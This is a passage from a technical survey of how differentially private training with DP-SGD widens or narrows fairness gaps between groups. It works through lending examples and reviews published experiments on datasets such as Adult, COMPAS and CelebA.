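Nichani and colleagues describe cases like the narrowing one as "free fairness", because some classifiers trained on noisy data had a smaller TPR gap than equally accurate classifiers trained on clean data. That comparison overstates the benefit of noise, because they adjusted the classifier only for the worse-served group. A lender with clean data could instead reverse 11% of its decisions in group B at random, which would produce the same 7-point gap with an average error rate of 14.5% across the two groups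 instead of 15.7%. Van Rooyen proves that noise can never lower the smallest error available under a fairness limit, since anyone with clean data could add the noise themselves. The narrower gap is better seen as a possible side benefit for a lender that has to add noise anyway.

The main analysis assumes that each group has equal numbers of positives and negatives, so base rates are equal and the result concerns error rates. In both examples, the most accurate classifier selects half of each group before and after the noise, because its errors raise FPR by the same amount as they lower TPR. The selection-rate gap therefore stays at zero, even in the widening example, where the gap in error rates grows from 0.1 to 7.3 percentage points. Nichani and colleagues say that analysing selection-rate parity would need different theoretical tools.

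Neural-network estimates of C on real data showed mostly weak effects. In Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, the difference stayed roughly flat as noise increased. In a US study of high-school students, where the task was to predict who scored in the top half in mathematics, the difference between white or Asian students and other students rose slightly and then fell slightly. The difference fell steadily only in an artificial task built from images of handwritten digits, where the "groups" were pairs of digits. The Adult test used only six numerical features. Its base rates also differ by sex, so the equal-base-rate assumption doesn't hold there.

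The noise levels in these experiments are also hard to translate into privacy. Nichani and colleagues report the noise variance instead of ε because the conversion depends on the training method. By the simplest bound they give, a set of features scaled to a length of at most 1 would need noise with a variance of about 94 for an ε close to 1 at δ = 0.00001. That much noise would hide almost any signal in one person's record. They also cite less demanding bounds for particular training methods, under which the required noise falls as the number of records grows.

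## Why private training harms some groups more than others

The replacement model shows what happens when noise destroys more of one group's predictions than another's, but not why it would. DP-SGD, the usual method for training a neural network privately, applies the same rule to every record regardless of group. The harm is unequal because that rule distorts some records more than others.

### One step of DP-SGD

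Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the true labels. Each example has a gradient, which lists how fast that example's loss would rise as each parameter rises. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a small random batch of examples and moves the parameters the opposite way. DP-SGD, which Abadi and co-authors introduced in 2016, adds clipping and noise:

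1. Draw a random batch and compute each example's gradient separately.
2. Clip every gradient that is longer than a fixed limit, which means shrinking it to the limit without changing its direction.
3. Add up the gradients.
4. Add Gaussian noise to every entry of the sum, with a standard deviation proportional to the limit.
5. Divide by the batch size, multiply by a small number called the learning rate, and subtract the result from the parameters.

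After clipping, adding or removing one person's data changes the sum of the gradients by at most the clipping limit, so noise of about that size can hide whether that person's data was included. The developer chooses the limit before training. A lower limit needs less noise but distorts more gradients. Each training step uses some of the privacy budget.

Suppose the lender trains a model with two parameters, using a clipping limit of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. A batch contains eight applicants from group A, each with the gradient (1, 0), and two from group B, each with the gradient (−3, 4). Group B's gradients have length 5, so clipping shrinks them to (−0.6, 0.8), while group A's stay the same. An applicant's loss changes by roughly minus the learning rate times the dot product of their own gradient and the batch average.

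| | Sum of gradients | Change in loss, group A | Change in loss, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without clipping | (2, 8) | −0.02 | −0.26 |
| With clipping | (6.8, 1.6) | −0.068 | +0.14 |

Without clipping, the step would have lowered the loss for both groups, and more for group B. Clipping turns the update by 63 degrees towards the direction that favours group A, so the step raises group B's loss instead.

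The noise then harms group B further. If its standard deviation is 1, that is about 15% of the first entry of the clipped sum but 62% of the second, to which only group B's applicants contribute.

### Group size and clipping

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed that DP-SGD reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. They trained one network to recognise gender from 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. They trained another to classify tweets as positive or negative, using 60,000 in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. In both tasks, accuracy fell more for the smaller group. The tweet task was partly artificial, because the private model learned so slowly that the researchers added an emoji indicating the sentiment to most of the tweets.

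To find the cause, they used MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, and cut the number of "8"s in the training data from 5,851 to 500. They then switched clipping and noise on and off.

| Training | Accuracy on "8" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 97% |
| Clipping only | 93% |
| Noise only | 93% |
| Both (ε = 6.23) | 77% |

Clipping and noise each lowered accuracy on "8", the rare digit, by 4 points when used alone, but by 20 points when used together. Accuracy on "2", a digit with plenty of examples, fell only from 99% to 98%. A batch of 256 images contains two or three "8"s, so the network depends heavily on those few gradients to learn the digit. These gradients are long enough to outweigh the noise if they aren't clipped, but clipping limits them to the same maximum length as all the others, and noise of about that size can swamp them. After 60 passes through the data, the average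 gradient for "8" still had a length of 110, compared with 11 for the common digits, so the network had not finished learning "8". Training it for longer didn't close the gap.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attributed the harm to a group's small size and the complexity of its data. Later evidence counts against size as the main cause, and even in their own experiment on classifying photographs of plants and animals, the private model did well on reptiles, which were relatively rare. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) reviews later work, including a 2021 study by Xu and co-authors in which DP-SGD harmed larger groups more when their gradients were longer.

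If the lender's batch has eight applicants from group B and two from group A, with the same gradients as before, clipping reduces the fall in group B's loss from 1.94 to 0.34. Group A, now the minority, does better with clipping than without it. Group size still matters, because a small group contributes less to the summed gradient, and because a model trained on few examples of a group tends to predict them badly, which keeps their gradients long.

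### Gradient length and borderline cases

Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, derived how much extra loss a single step of DP-SGD causes a group. Leaving out a correction that they found to be negligible, the two parts are

extra loss from clipping ≈ learning rate × (group's gradient · [average gradient − average clipped gradient])

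extra loss from noise ≈ ½ × learning rate² × noise variance × group's curvature

For group B in the original batch, the clipping part is 0.40, the difference between a fall of 0.26 and a rise of 0.14. For group A it is −0.048, so clipping helps that group. The noise part depends on curvature, or how sharply the group's loss bends upwards as the parameters move. Noise is as likely to push a parameter up as down, so its direct effects on the loss cancel out on average. But where the loss curves upwards, a push either way tends to raise it.

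Both parts depend on the applicants' features. Logistic regression is a simple classifier that predicts the probability f that an applicant would repay. Its gradient is the prediction error times the list of features, and its curvature is f(1 − f) times the squared length of that list. Doubling the features doubles the gradient for the same error and quadruples the curvature for the same prediction. An applicant with f = 0.5, on the decision boundary, has about five times the curvature of one with f = 0.95 and the same features. This fits the intuition that a slight shift in the boundary changes decisions only for people close to it.

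Tran and colleagues tested the theory on eight public datasets, repeating each configuration 100 times. The groups included men and women, people over and under 60, and red and white wines. Groups with larger features tended to have more extra loss. Changing the relative sizes of the groups in three of the datasets did not noticeably change the gradients or the extra loss.

Those are mostly correlations, but they also intervened on the suspected causes. Standardising the features separately within each group reduced both the extra loss and the difference in it between groups, but it requires knowing each person's group when making predictions. Penalising differences between groups in the clipping and noise parts reduced unfairness in six of the eight datasets.

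The paper's theorem about clipping is much weaker than its experimental results. The theorem shows that clipping does more harm to a group whose gradients are long enough, but the required length is very large. In the lender's original batch, group B's gradients would need a length of about 26 for the theorem to apply, but clipping already raised the group's loss at a length of 5.

### The direction of the update

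Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, distinguished between clipping's effects on the length and the direction of a batch's average gradient. An error in length is fairly harmless, since the model still moves towards lower loss and a different learning rate can compensate, but an error in direction can lead to a worse model. Noise changes the direction randomly at each step, so its errors tend to cancel out over training. But if clipping shortens the same group's gradients at every step, the errors accumulate.

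They tested this on MNIST without any noise, with "8" making up about 1% of the training data. One network took steps with the clipped length but the original direction, and another used the original length but the clipped direction. The network with the clipped length reached 99.0% accuracy on "2" and 93.5% on "8". The network with the clipped direction reached 96.8% on "2" and 84.1% on "8".

Their remedy adapts an earlier method that shrinks every gradient by the same factor. In the lender's batch, dividing all ten gradients by 5 brings the longest within the limit and gives a sum of (0.4, 1.6), which has the same direction as the unclipped (2, 8). The drawback is that the sum's length is 1.65 instead of 7, while the noise is as large as before.

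The table gives the accuracies they report, in per cent. For the faces, which come from CelebA, the task is to recognise gender.

| | No privacy | DP-SGD | Equal shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit "2" | 98.0 | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| Digit "8" | 84.3 | 26.3 | 65.5 |
| Faces without glasses | 95.8 | 86.5 | 94.2 |
| Faces with glasses | 89.7 | 74.0 | 84.5 |

The improvement is good evidence that direction matters, but the remedy leaves a sizeable gap, and Demelius and colleagues doubt that it works reliably across training settings. The harm also varies considerably with the details of training. DP-SGD reached only 26% on "8" here at ε = 5.90, compared with 77% in the 2019 experiment at ε = 6.23. The two experiments had a similar number of "8"s but used different networks.

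These explanations are compatible. When a model predicts a group badly, either because it has few examples of the group or because the group is hard to predict, the group's gradients are long. Clipping shortens them more than other people's, which moves the update away from the direction that would reduce the group's error. Noise makes predictions worse still, especially for borderline cases. *SoftAdaClip* (2025) still starts from this account, warning that a single fixed clipping limit can suppress the updates of whichever group has longer gradients.

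### What a loss of accuracy says about the two criteria

The 2019, 2021 and 2022 studies that proposed these explanations measured accuracy or loss instead of TPR, FPR and selection rates. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe equal accuracy as a weaker form of equalised odds, but equalised odds guarantees equal accuracy only when base rates are equal or the common TPR equals one minus the common FPR. The lender's original classifier has equal error rates, yet its accuracy is 0.85 in group A and 0.88 in group B. The relationship is

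accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)

Suppose that private training changes the lender's decisions only in group B. The table gives four possible results.

| Group B after private training | Accuracy | TPR | FPR | Selection rate | Selection gap with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Lender rejects everyone | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Lender makes more bad loans | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
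| Both kinds of mistake increase | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Lender becomes more cautious | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.37 |

In three of these cases accuracy falls by 0.08, but the selection gap more than doubles in one, shrinks in another and stays the same in the third. In the last case accuracy doesn't change, but half of the good applicants who used to get loans no longer do.

If accuracy falls by 0.08, either TPR has fallen by at least 0.08 or FPR has risen by at least 0.08, because the weights p and 1 − p add up to 1. So if the groups started with equal TPRs and FPRs and private training changed decisions in only one of them, as in the table, a loss of accuracy in that group means that equalised odds no longer holds. The loss does not show whether selection-rate parity still holds.

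The face experiment has the same ambiguity. In CelebA, 12% of the images of men show glasses but only 2% of the images of women do, so base rates differ greatly between the groups with and without glasses. An accuracy of 74% doesn't show whether the network mistook women for men or men for women. In the digit experiment, every "8" has the same true label, so accuracy on "8" is a kind of TPR, but there is no other group of "8"s to compare it with.

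Loss is even less closely tied to the criteria, because it can change without changing any decision. If the model's estimate of the probability that a good applicant will repay falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the applicant's logarithmic loss, the usual measure, rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but they still get the loan if the threshold is 0.5.

### Why more data can shrink the effect

*Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* addresses equalised odds and selection-rate parity directly. It argues that models with similar parameters make similar decisions, and that private training on enough data yields parameters close to those of the best non-private model.

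An applicant's confidence margin is the model's score for their true label minus its highest score for any other label. The margin is positive if the prediction is right, negative if it is wrong, and close to zero in borderline cases. The main assumption is that moving the parameters by a distance D changes the margin by at most L × D, for some number L that can differ between applicants. In a linear model, L is twice the length of the applicant's features. A prediction can then switch between right and wrong only if the size of the margin is at most L × D, which leads to

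share of predictions that switch ≤ D × average of (L / size of margin)

If D is 0.01, L is 2 and every margin is 0.5 in group A and 0.1 in group B, the bound allows at most 4% of predictions to switch in group A and 20% in group B. No predictions can actually switch, because every margin is larger than 0.02, and the paper uses a tighter version of the bound that accounts for this.

The same inequality applies separately to people who would repay and people who would default, so it limits changes in TPR and FPR, and therefore in the selection rate. Equalised odds and selection-rate parity both vary smoothly with the parameters.

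The other half of the argument shows that, with high probability, D is at most a constant times √d / (nε), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of parameters and n the number of records. A model with 100 times as many parameters therefore needs about ten times as many records to keep the same bound. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction and so has a single best model. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets this requirement, but the neural networks in the 2019 and 2022 experiments do not.

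The proof also assumes that every gradient has a limited length, so its version of DP-SGD omits clipping, the step that earlier studies mostly blamed. Collecting more records of the same kind reduces the effect of the noise, but it does not correct the average update if a fixed clipping limit turns that update away from group B. The theorem and the experiments are therefore consistent.

In a test, the researchers trained logistic regression models at ε = 1, with sex as the sensitive attribute. With 99% probability, the bounds below limit how much privacy can change the average difference between a group's rate and the overall rate.

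| Data | Training records | Selection-rate parity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 182,339 | 0.0975 | 0.0975 |
| American Community Survey | 1,498,050 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 |

The bounds for the two criteria are identical to four decimal places, so they can't be used to predict which one privacy will affect more. When the researchers trained 100 private models, fairness approached the non-private level as n and ε grew, roughly as the theory predicts, but the actual changes were much smaller than the bound. Most of this gap came from overestimating D and L. The bound was tight up to a small factor when calculated from the true distance and both models, but a lender that needs privacy normally could not use that information.

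At ε = 1, the bounds became informative at about 100,000 records. At the same rate, the CelebA bound would be about 9 for a lender with 2,000 records, which is useless because the bounded quantity can't exceed 1. Even a small bound means only that the private model is about as fair as the non-private one, and the non-private model may be very unfair.

Group size matters when the lender wants to know how the model will treat future applicants rather than those in its records. Estimating a group's rates from a sample adds an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of records from that group. For equalised odds, only records that share both a group and a true label count towards each estimate. Good applicants in group B are only a tenth of the lender's data, so their rate is harder to estimate than that of group B as a whole. This error shrinks more slowly than the effect of privacy,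 so with a lot of data it may well be the larger problem.

More data doesn't help if it keeps adding new subgroups. Sanyal and colleagues consider data with a few large subgroups and many tiny ones. The number of tiny subgroups grows in proportion to the number of records, so many of them appear only once or not at all, however large the dataset. A private algorithm can't rely on a single record, so it can't learn what is distinctive about a subgroup that appears once.

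They prove that for ε below 1.11 and δ below 0.01, there are such distributions on which a private algorithm can have an overall error rate under 2.5% but an error rate at least 50 percentage points higher on the tiny subgroups. The result assumes that the algorithm makes no mistakes on subgroups that appear more than once. It also assumes that nothing learned about one subgroup helps with another, which is pessimistic for most real data. But real data can contain many tiny subgroups. When they split CelebA by all 40 of its attributes, many combinations contained only one image.

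### When a TPR gap already exists

Confidence margins also help explain why privacy can widen an existing gap. In *Towards Understanding the Fairness of Differentially Private Margin Classifiers*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues studied logistic regression and two kinds of support vector machine. These classifiers separate positives from negatives with a boundary and depend on how far people lie from it. The researchers trained each one with three private algorithms, including DP-SGD, at ε from 1 to 8. The positive label in each dataset was the favourable one, such as not reoffending.

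| Data | Groups | TPR gap without privacy (linear support vector machine) | Effect of privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Black and white defendants | 0.117 | Wider |
| Adult | Men and women | 0.072 | Wider |
| Default (credit card payments) | Men and women | 0.006 | About the same |

The other classifiers showed the same pattern. Group size again explained little. Black defendants outnumbered white defendants by about 1.5 to 1 in the COMPAS data, but the TPR for Black defendants fell further. On the Default dataset, privacy left the TPR gap roughly unchanged even when the researchers made women outnumber men by ten to one.

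One explanation is that a group with a low true positive rate (TPR) tends to have accepted members close to the decision boundary and rejected members far from it. Suppose that each group has 100 good applicants, and that the noise from private training moves the boundary enough to reverse half of the borderline decisions. In group A, the lender accepts 90, with 6 borderline cases among the accepted and 6 among the rejected. Three people lose their loans and three gain them, so the total stays at 90. In group B, the lender accepts 70, with 20 borderline cases among the accepted and 8 among the rejected. Ten people lose their loans and four gain them, leaving 64. The TPR gap grows from 0.20 to 0.26.

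The researchers then removed bias from the data before applying differential privacy. This cut the non-private TPR gaps to 0.050 on COMPAS and to under 0.03 on Adult. Privacy then widened the gaps much less, and in some cases not at all.

A classifier that is fair without privacy can become unfair when trained privately, because groups with the same TPR can have different margins. Ruan and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the private version of a fair classifier will also be fair. Suppose the lender accepts 80 of 100 good applicants in each group, and 10 of the 20 it rejects in each group are borderline. If 10 of the accepted applicants are borderline in group A and 40 in group B, reversing half of the borderline decisions in each group leaves group A at 80 accepted and reduces group B to 65. To predict whether privacy will create a gap, a lender should therefore compare how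 close each group's applicants are to the boundary, as well as their TPRs.

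## Fairness gaps measured in privately trained classifiers

Three experiments measured both the selection gap and gaps in error rates in classifiers trained with DP-SGD. Privacy sometimes narrowed one gap while widening the other, and some of the models with the smallest gaps were hardly better than guessing. The results also conflict on whether better training settings undo the harm.

### Smile detection at three privacy levels

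Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2020), in *Neither Private Nor Fair*, trained a network to tell whether people in CelebA photographs were smiling. Each training set had 30,000 images, half of them of smiling people. They varied the share of men from 30% down to 0.1% (30 images). For each set, they trained one model without differential privacy and others at ε = 16.2, 4.98 and 1.15. With 10% men, overall accuracy was 91.7% without differential privacy, then 87.5%, 85.6% and 71.1% as ε fell.

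At every privacy level, the selection-rate and TPR gaps between women and men grew when men were very rare. In the most unbalanced data, the most private model had a smaller selection-rate gap but a larger TPR gap.

The gap identity explains how this can happen. Farrand and colleagues treat smiling as unrelated to gender. If the base rate is 0.5 for both women and men, the base-rate term disappears and

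selection gap = ½ × TPR gap + ½ × FPR gap

The two gaps on the right can cancel each other out, as in these invented figures:

| Model | Women, TPR / FPR | Men, TPR / FPR | TPR gap | FPR gap | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less private | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.75 / 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| More private | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |

The more private model misses more of the smiling men but probably also labels many unsmiling men as smiling, which would explain why it marks half of each group as smiling. Farrand and colleagues suggest that the private model's positive predictions had become less reliable, which fits this explanation, but they did not report the false positive rates needed to test it directly. Each private training run took 20 hours and they don't describe repeating any, so a small difference between models trained on only 30 men could also be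 due to chance.

### A model tuned for privacy

Before training a network, a developer has to choose settings such as the learning rate, the number of layers and, for DP-SGD, the clipping limit. Researchers often find settings that suit a non-private model and then reuse them for private training. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues suspected that this habit was responsible for much of the unfairness that earlier studies had blamed on privacy. They compared three models:

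- a non-private model with the best settings they could find for it
- an "untuned" private model, which used the same settings with DP-SGD at ε = 27
- a "tuned" private model, with settings chosen for DP-SGD, which used ε = 5 for the final training and another 22 for the search.

They chose settings by AUC, which measures how well the scores rank positives above negatives (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). To measure the gaps, they counted every score of at least 0.5 as a positive prediction. Their groups were the combinations of race and sex, and each gap is the largest difference between any two groups. The equalised-odds gap is the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps.

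The table gives averages over ten training runs, in the order non-private, untuned private, tuned private.

| Data | AUC | Selection gap | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.91, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.275, 0.468, 0.238 | 0.785, 0.801, 0.800 |
| ACS Income | 0.89, 0.82, 0.88 | 0.422, 0.611, 0.256 | 0.436, 0.850, 0.376 |
| ACS Employment | 0.88, 0.81, 0.87 | 0.438, 0.532, 0.315 | 0.588, 0.662, 0.287 |
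| LSAC | 0.83, 0.78, 0.80 | 0.306, 0.201, 0.169 | 0.255, 0.285, 0.198 |
| COMPAS | 0.69, 0.53, 0.69 | 0.510, 0.332, 0.369 | 0.559, 0.391, 0.373 |

The tuned private model had a smaller selection gap than the non-private model on all five datasets, and a smaller equalised-odds gap on four. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues concluded that DP-SGD does not systematically widen disparities. They hypothesise that clipping and noise may prevent overfitting.

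The untuned model widened both gaps on Adult and the two ACS datasets. On COMPAS it narrowed both, but only because it had learned almost nothing. It predicted re-arrest for 58% of the Black men who were later re-arrested and 56% of those who were not, so its J for that group was about 0.01.

On LSAC, where a positive means passing the bar exam, the untuned model narrowed the selection gap and widened the equalised-odds gap. White women and Black men had nearly the highest and lowest predicted pass rates, and their base rates were 0.82 and 0.53. The identity splits the gap between them as follows, with small rounding differences:

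| | Non-private | Untuned private | Tuned private |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR term | 0.102 | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| FPR term | 0.079 | 0.092 | 0.063 |
| Base-rate term | 0.122 | 0.059 | 0.081 |
| Selection gap | 0.304 | 0.200 | 0.164 |

The untuned private model predicted that nearly everyone would pass, so selection rates and TPRs could not differ much between groups. The FPR gap still grew, from 0.24 to 0.28, because the model predicted a pass for 90% of the white women who didn't pass, up from 58% without privacy, while the same rate for Black men rose less, from 34% to 61%.

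The reported equalised-odds gap between these two groups rose because it counts only the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps. The mean of the two gaps fell from 0.198 to 0.178, so an auditor who used the mean would have reported an improvement. The 0.03 rise in the equalised-odds gap is also smaller than the variation between training runs, whereas the fall of about 0.11 in the selection gap is much larger than that variation.

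The fixed threshold of 0.5 also makes the fairness gaps hard to interpret. On Adult, the untuned model predicted incomes above $50,000 for 43% of white men, compared with 27% for the non-private model, while 31% actually earned that much. If private training raises everyone's score by the same amount, AUC doesn't change, but selection rates and error rates do. A lender accepting far too many people would probably raise the threshold. To separate this effect from a real loss of information about one group, researchers would need to compare models at the same overall selection rate, which none of the three studies did.

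### Gaps that depend on a handful of people

The equalised-odds gap on Adult barely changed between the three models, at 0.785, 0.801 and 0.800, but this is weak evidence that privacy made no difference because the figure depends on very few people. The test data contained five American Indian women who earned more than $50,000, and the tuned model identified four of them. It missed the only woman in the racial category "Other" who earned that much, so its gap of 0.800 is the difference between four out of five and none out of one.

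COMPAS has a similar problem. In both the non-private and tuned models, the lowest TPR is for women in the category "Other", and the test data include only 11 such women who were re-arrested. The non-private model identified 1.7 of them on average and the tuned model identified 3. This difference accounts for more than half of the fall in the equalised-odds gap.

Small groups also tend to exaggerate the largest gap. If a model selects each person with probability 0.5, two groups of 20 people will still have selection rates that differ by about 0.13 on average. With 16 groups, as in the ACS data, the largest difference will usually be larger than that.

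Santana de Oliveira and colleagues had good reason to keep these groups, since earlier studies had dropped real minorities or created artificial ones. They also published each group's rates, so readers can compare just the two largest groups in each dataset. These are white men and white women in every dataset except COMPAS, where they are Black men and white men. The order is again non-private, untuned private, tuned private.

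| Data | Selection gap | Larger of the TPR and FPR gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.181, 0.350, 0.170 | 0.083, 0.324, 0.075 |
| ACS Income | 0.070, 0.013, 0.012 | 0.085, 0.072, 0.110 |
| ACS Employment | 0.036, 0.000, 0.002 | 0.058, 0.077, 0.098 |
| LSAC | 0.004, 0.003, 0.002 | 0.053, 0.025, 0.031 |
| COMPAS | 0.239, 0.069, 0.177 | 0.217, 0.068, 0.157 |

On the Adult dataset, the untuned private model nearly quadrupled the error-rate gap between white men and white women. Tuning reversed this increase, but neither change was visible in the headline gap.

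The claim about selection rates holds under this check, because the tuned model still has a smaller selection gap than the non-private one on all five datasets. The claim about equalised odds is weaker, because the error-rate gap between the largest groups grew on both ACS datasets, which Santana de Oliveira and colleagues call their clearest examples. In ACS Income, the tuned model wrongly predicted a high income for 29% of the lower-earning white women and 18% of the lower-earning white men. These extra false positives among women offset their lower base rate, so the selection gap almost vanished.

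The ACS comparisons are also weakened because the three models must have been tested on different people. A group's base rate in the test data follows from its selection rate, TPR and FPR, and should be the same for every model tested on the same data. For Native Hawaiian women in ACS Income, it is 0.57 for the non-private model, 0.53 for the untuned one and 0.29 for the tuned one. The researchers probably drew a new sample from the survey each time. For a group of about 15 to 20 people, a new sample could easily change a gap by more than privacy does. The base rates for Adult, LSAC and COMPAS match across models.

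### Whether tuning repairs the gaps

Demelius and colleagues used larger groups to test the claim about tuning. They compared men with women on Adult, LSAC and COMPAS, and people with and without vision difficulties on ACS Employment. On CelebA, their network predicted gender, and they compared people with and without glasses. All the private models in the table were trained with ε = 5, and the developer aimed to maximise accuracy. The figures are in the same order as before and are averages over five training runs.

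| Data | Accuracy | Selection gap | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.856, 0.849, 0.853 | 0.171, 0.183, 0.168 | 0.066, 0.082, 0.065 |
| LSAC | 0.858, 0.824, 0.830 | 0.003, 0.002, 0.005 | 0.041, 0.006, 0.005 |
| COMPAS | 0.653, 0.546, 0.648 | 0.264, 0.050, 0.270 | 0.244, 0.073, 0.285 |
| ACS Employment | 0.833, 0.832, 0.833 | 0.385, 0.414, 0.410 | 0.418, 0.477, 0.476 |
| CelebA | 0.961, 0.938, 0.944 | 0.399, 0.391, 0.391 | 0.171, 0.269, 0.254 |

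Without tuning, private training significantly widened the selection-rate gap on Adult and ACS Employment, and it significantly widened the equalised-odds gap on those two datasets and CelebA. Tuning corrected both gaps on Adult but did not significantly narrow either gap on any other dataset.

On ACS Employment, differential privacy barely reduced accuracy, and the difference in accuracy between the two groups did not grow. Both fairness gaps increased, however, and a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed this.

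The two criteria diverge most clearly on CelebA, where the equalised-odds gap rose by about 0.10 without tuning while the selection-rate gap hardly changed. A positive prediction here means "man". Estimates from the published accuracies, gaps and base rates suggest that the share of women with glasses misclassified as men rose from about 20% to 31%, while for women without glasses it rose only from about 3% to 4%. About 80% of the people with glasses were men, compared with 39% of the others, so the selection-rate gap was already large. By the same estimates, the extra errors on women with glasses widened it by about 0.04, but the network also became worse at telling men from women in general, and the fall in J narrowed the gap by about 0.04.

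COMPAS is another case in which a poor model can look fair. The untuned private model had much smaller gaps than the non-private one, but its accuracy was only 0.546, compared with about 0.52 for predicting that nobody would be re-arrested. Tuning restored most of the accuracy but also brought back the gaps, and the tuned model's equalised-odds gap was larger than the non-private model's.

Demelius and colleagues also report results for the clipping limit that gave the worst accuracy. On ACS Employment, that limit lowered accuracy from 0.832 to 0.663, but it also narrowed the selection-rate gap from 0.414 to 0.169 and the equalised-odds gap from 0.477 to 0.140. A developer who chose settings by the gaps alone would therefore have picked the less accurate model.

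The way a developer chooses settings also affects which datasets privacy appears to widen the fairness gaps on. When Demelius and colleagues chose settings by AUC instead of accuracy, privacy no longer significantly widened either gap on Adult, but it widened both on COMPAS. Tuning then removed the widening on COMPAS. They did not correct their significance tests for the number of comparisons, so a few of these results may be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the overall pattern in equalised odds, where the gap widened significantly in 8 of 15 combinations of dataset and selection method, compared with 5 for the selection-rate gap.

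Their conclusion is less favourable to tuning than that of Santana de Oliveira and colleagues, partly because the two studies compared different groups. On LSAC, the selection-rate gap without privacy was 0.306 across combinations of race and sex, but 0.003 between men and women, so privacy and tuning had almost no gap to change in the second comparison.

Demelius and colleagues also reanalysed the earlier study's published averages and found that the untuned private model had significantly widened the selection gap on two of the five datasets and the equalised-odds gap on only one. Tuning significantly narrowed each gap on three. The earlier results therefore show that tuning can help, but not that it does so reliably. Tuning is still worthwhile because it improved accuracy on every dataset in the later study, and models with similar accuracy then had more similar accuracy gaps.

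### The privacy cost of tuning

Each setting a developer tries on private data reveals something about that data, so the settings finally chosen can leak information. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues included this leakage in their privacy accounting, which brought the tuned model's total ε to 27. They gave the untuned model the same total and used all of it for training. The tuned model did better even though its final training run used much less of the privacy budget, which strengthens the case for tuning.

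At a total ε of 27, the formal privacy guarantee sets no meaningful limit, because it allows one person's record to multiply the probability of an outcome by up to about 500 billion. The actual leakage may be far smaller.

Demelius and colleagues report ε = 5, but this covers only the training of a single model. They searched up to 384 private configurations for each dataset and did not count the privacy loss from the search. They acknowledge this and cite evidence that such searches leak very little in practice. Reusing settings from a non-private model has the same problem, because the developer chose those settings using the same records without privacy protection. So neither study's untuned model has a guarantee that covers the whole procedure.

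Methods for private hyperparameter tuning exist, but Demelius and colleagues call them immature. For now, a lender comparing two private models should ask whether each ε includes the privacy loss from tuning.

### A test of DPSGD-Global-Adapt

DPSGD-Global-Adapt, the remedy from Esipova and colleagues, shrinks all gradients by the same factor instead of clipping only the large ones. They tested it with one fixed group of settings. Demelius and colleagues repeated the comparison over many settings, with and without tuning.

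It helped somewhat on CelebA. Without tuning, accuracy rose from 0.938 to 0.942 and the equalised-odds gap fell from 0.269 to 0.240. With tuning, the gap fell from 0.254 to 0.235, but this drop was not significant. Both reduced gaps are still well above the non-private gap of 0.171.

Elsewhere there was little sign of an effect on either criterion. Each gap had 30 comparisons, covering five datasets, three ways of choosing settings, and tuned and untuned versions. DPSGD-Global-Adapt significantly improved the selection-rate gap in one comparison and the equalised-odds gap in two. At a 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce one or two such results in 30 independent tests.

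It improved overall AUC in many cases and rarely did harm. Demelius and colleagues reasonably call it an acceptable alternative to standard DP-SGD, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to fix either gap.

### Newer results from 2026

The closest recent replication is Naidu's *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026). It proposes a new fairness measure that accounts for each group's exposure to membership inference, but it also reports the gaps in equalised odds and selection rate. Naidu trained small networks at five privacy levels, with 50 random starts at each level, which gives much steadier averages than five or ten runs. Naidu kept the settings and the threshold of 0.5 the same throughout, so the results are comparable to those for the untuned models above.

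Besides Adult and COMPAS, the table includes Bias in Bios, a collection of online biographies. The task is to tell professors from nurses, with "professor" as the positive label. The table gives results for no privacy, ε = 1 and ε = 0.1, in that order.

| Data | Accuracy | Selection gap | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by sex | 0.829, 0.825, 0.751 | 0.184, 0.185, 0.187 | 0.136, 0.216, 0.253 |
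| Adult, by race | 0.829, 0.825, 0.751 | 0.104, 0.092, 0.106 | 0.113, 0.101, 0.189 |
| COMPAS, by race | 0.682, 0.678, 0.590 | 0.242, 0.228, 0.127 | 0.246, 0.239, 0.134 |
| Bias in Bios, by gender | 0.960, 0.944, 0.560 | 0.523, 0.514, 0.079 | 0.070, 0.087, 0.078 |

At ε = 1, the equalised-odds gap between men and women on Adult was 0.08 wider than without privacy, while the selection gap was the same. On Bias in Bios, the selection gap narrowed slightly and the equalised-odds gap widened slightly. Both gaps narrowed a little on COMPAS and for race on Adult. The sex and race results on Adult come from the same predictions, so the measured effect of privacy on a single model's fairness can depend on which groups an auditor compares.

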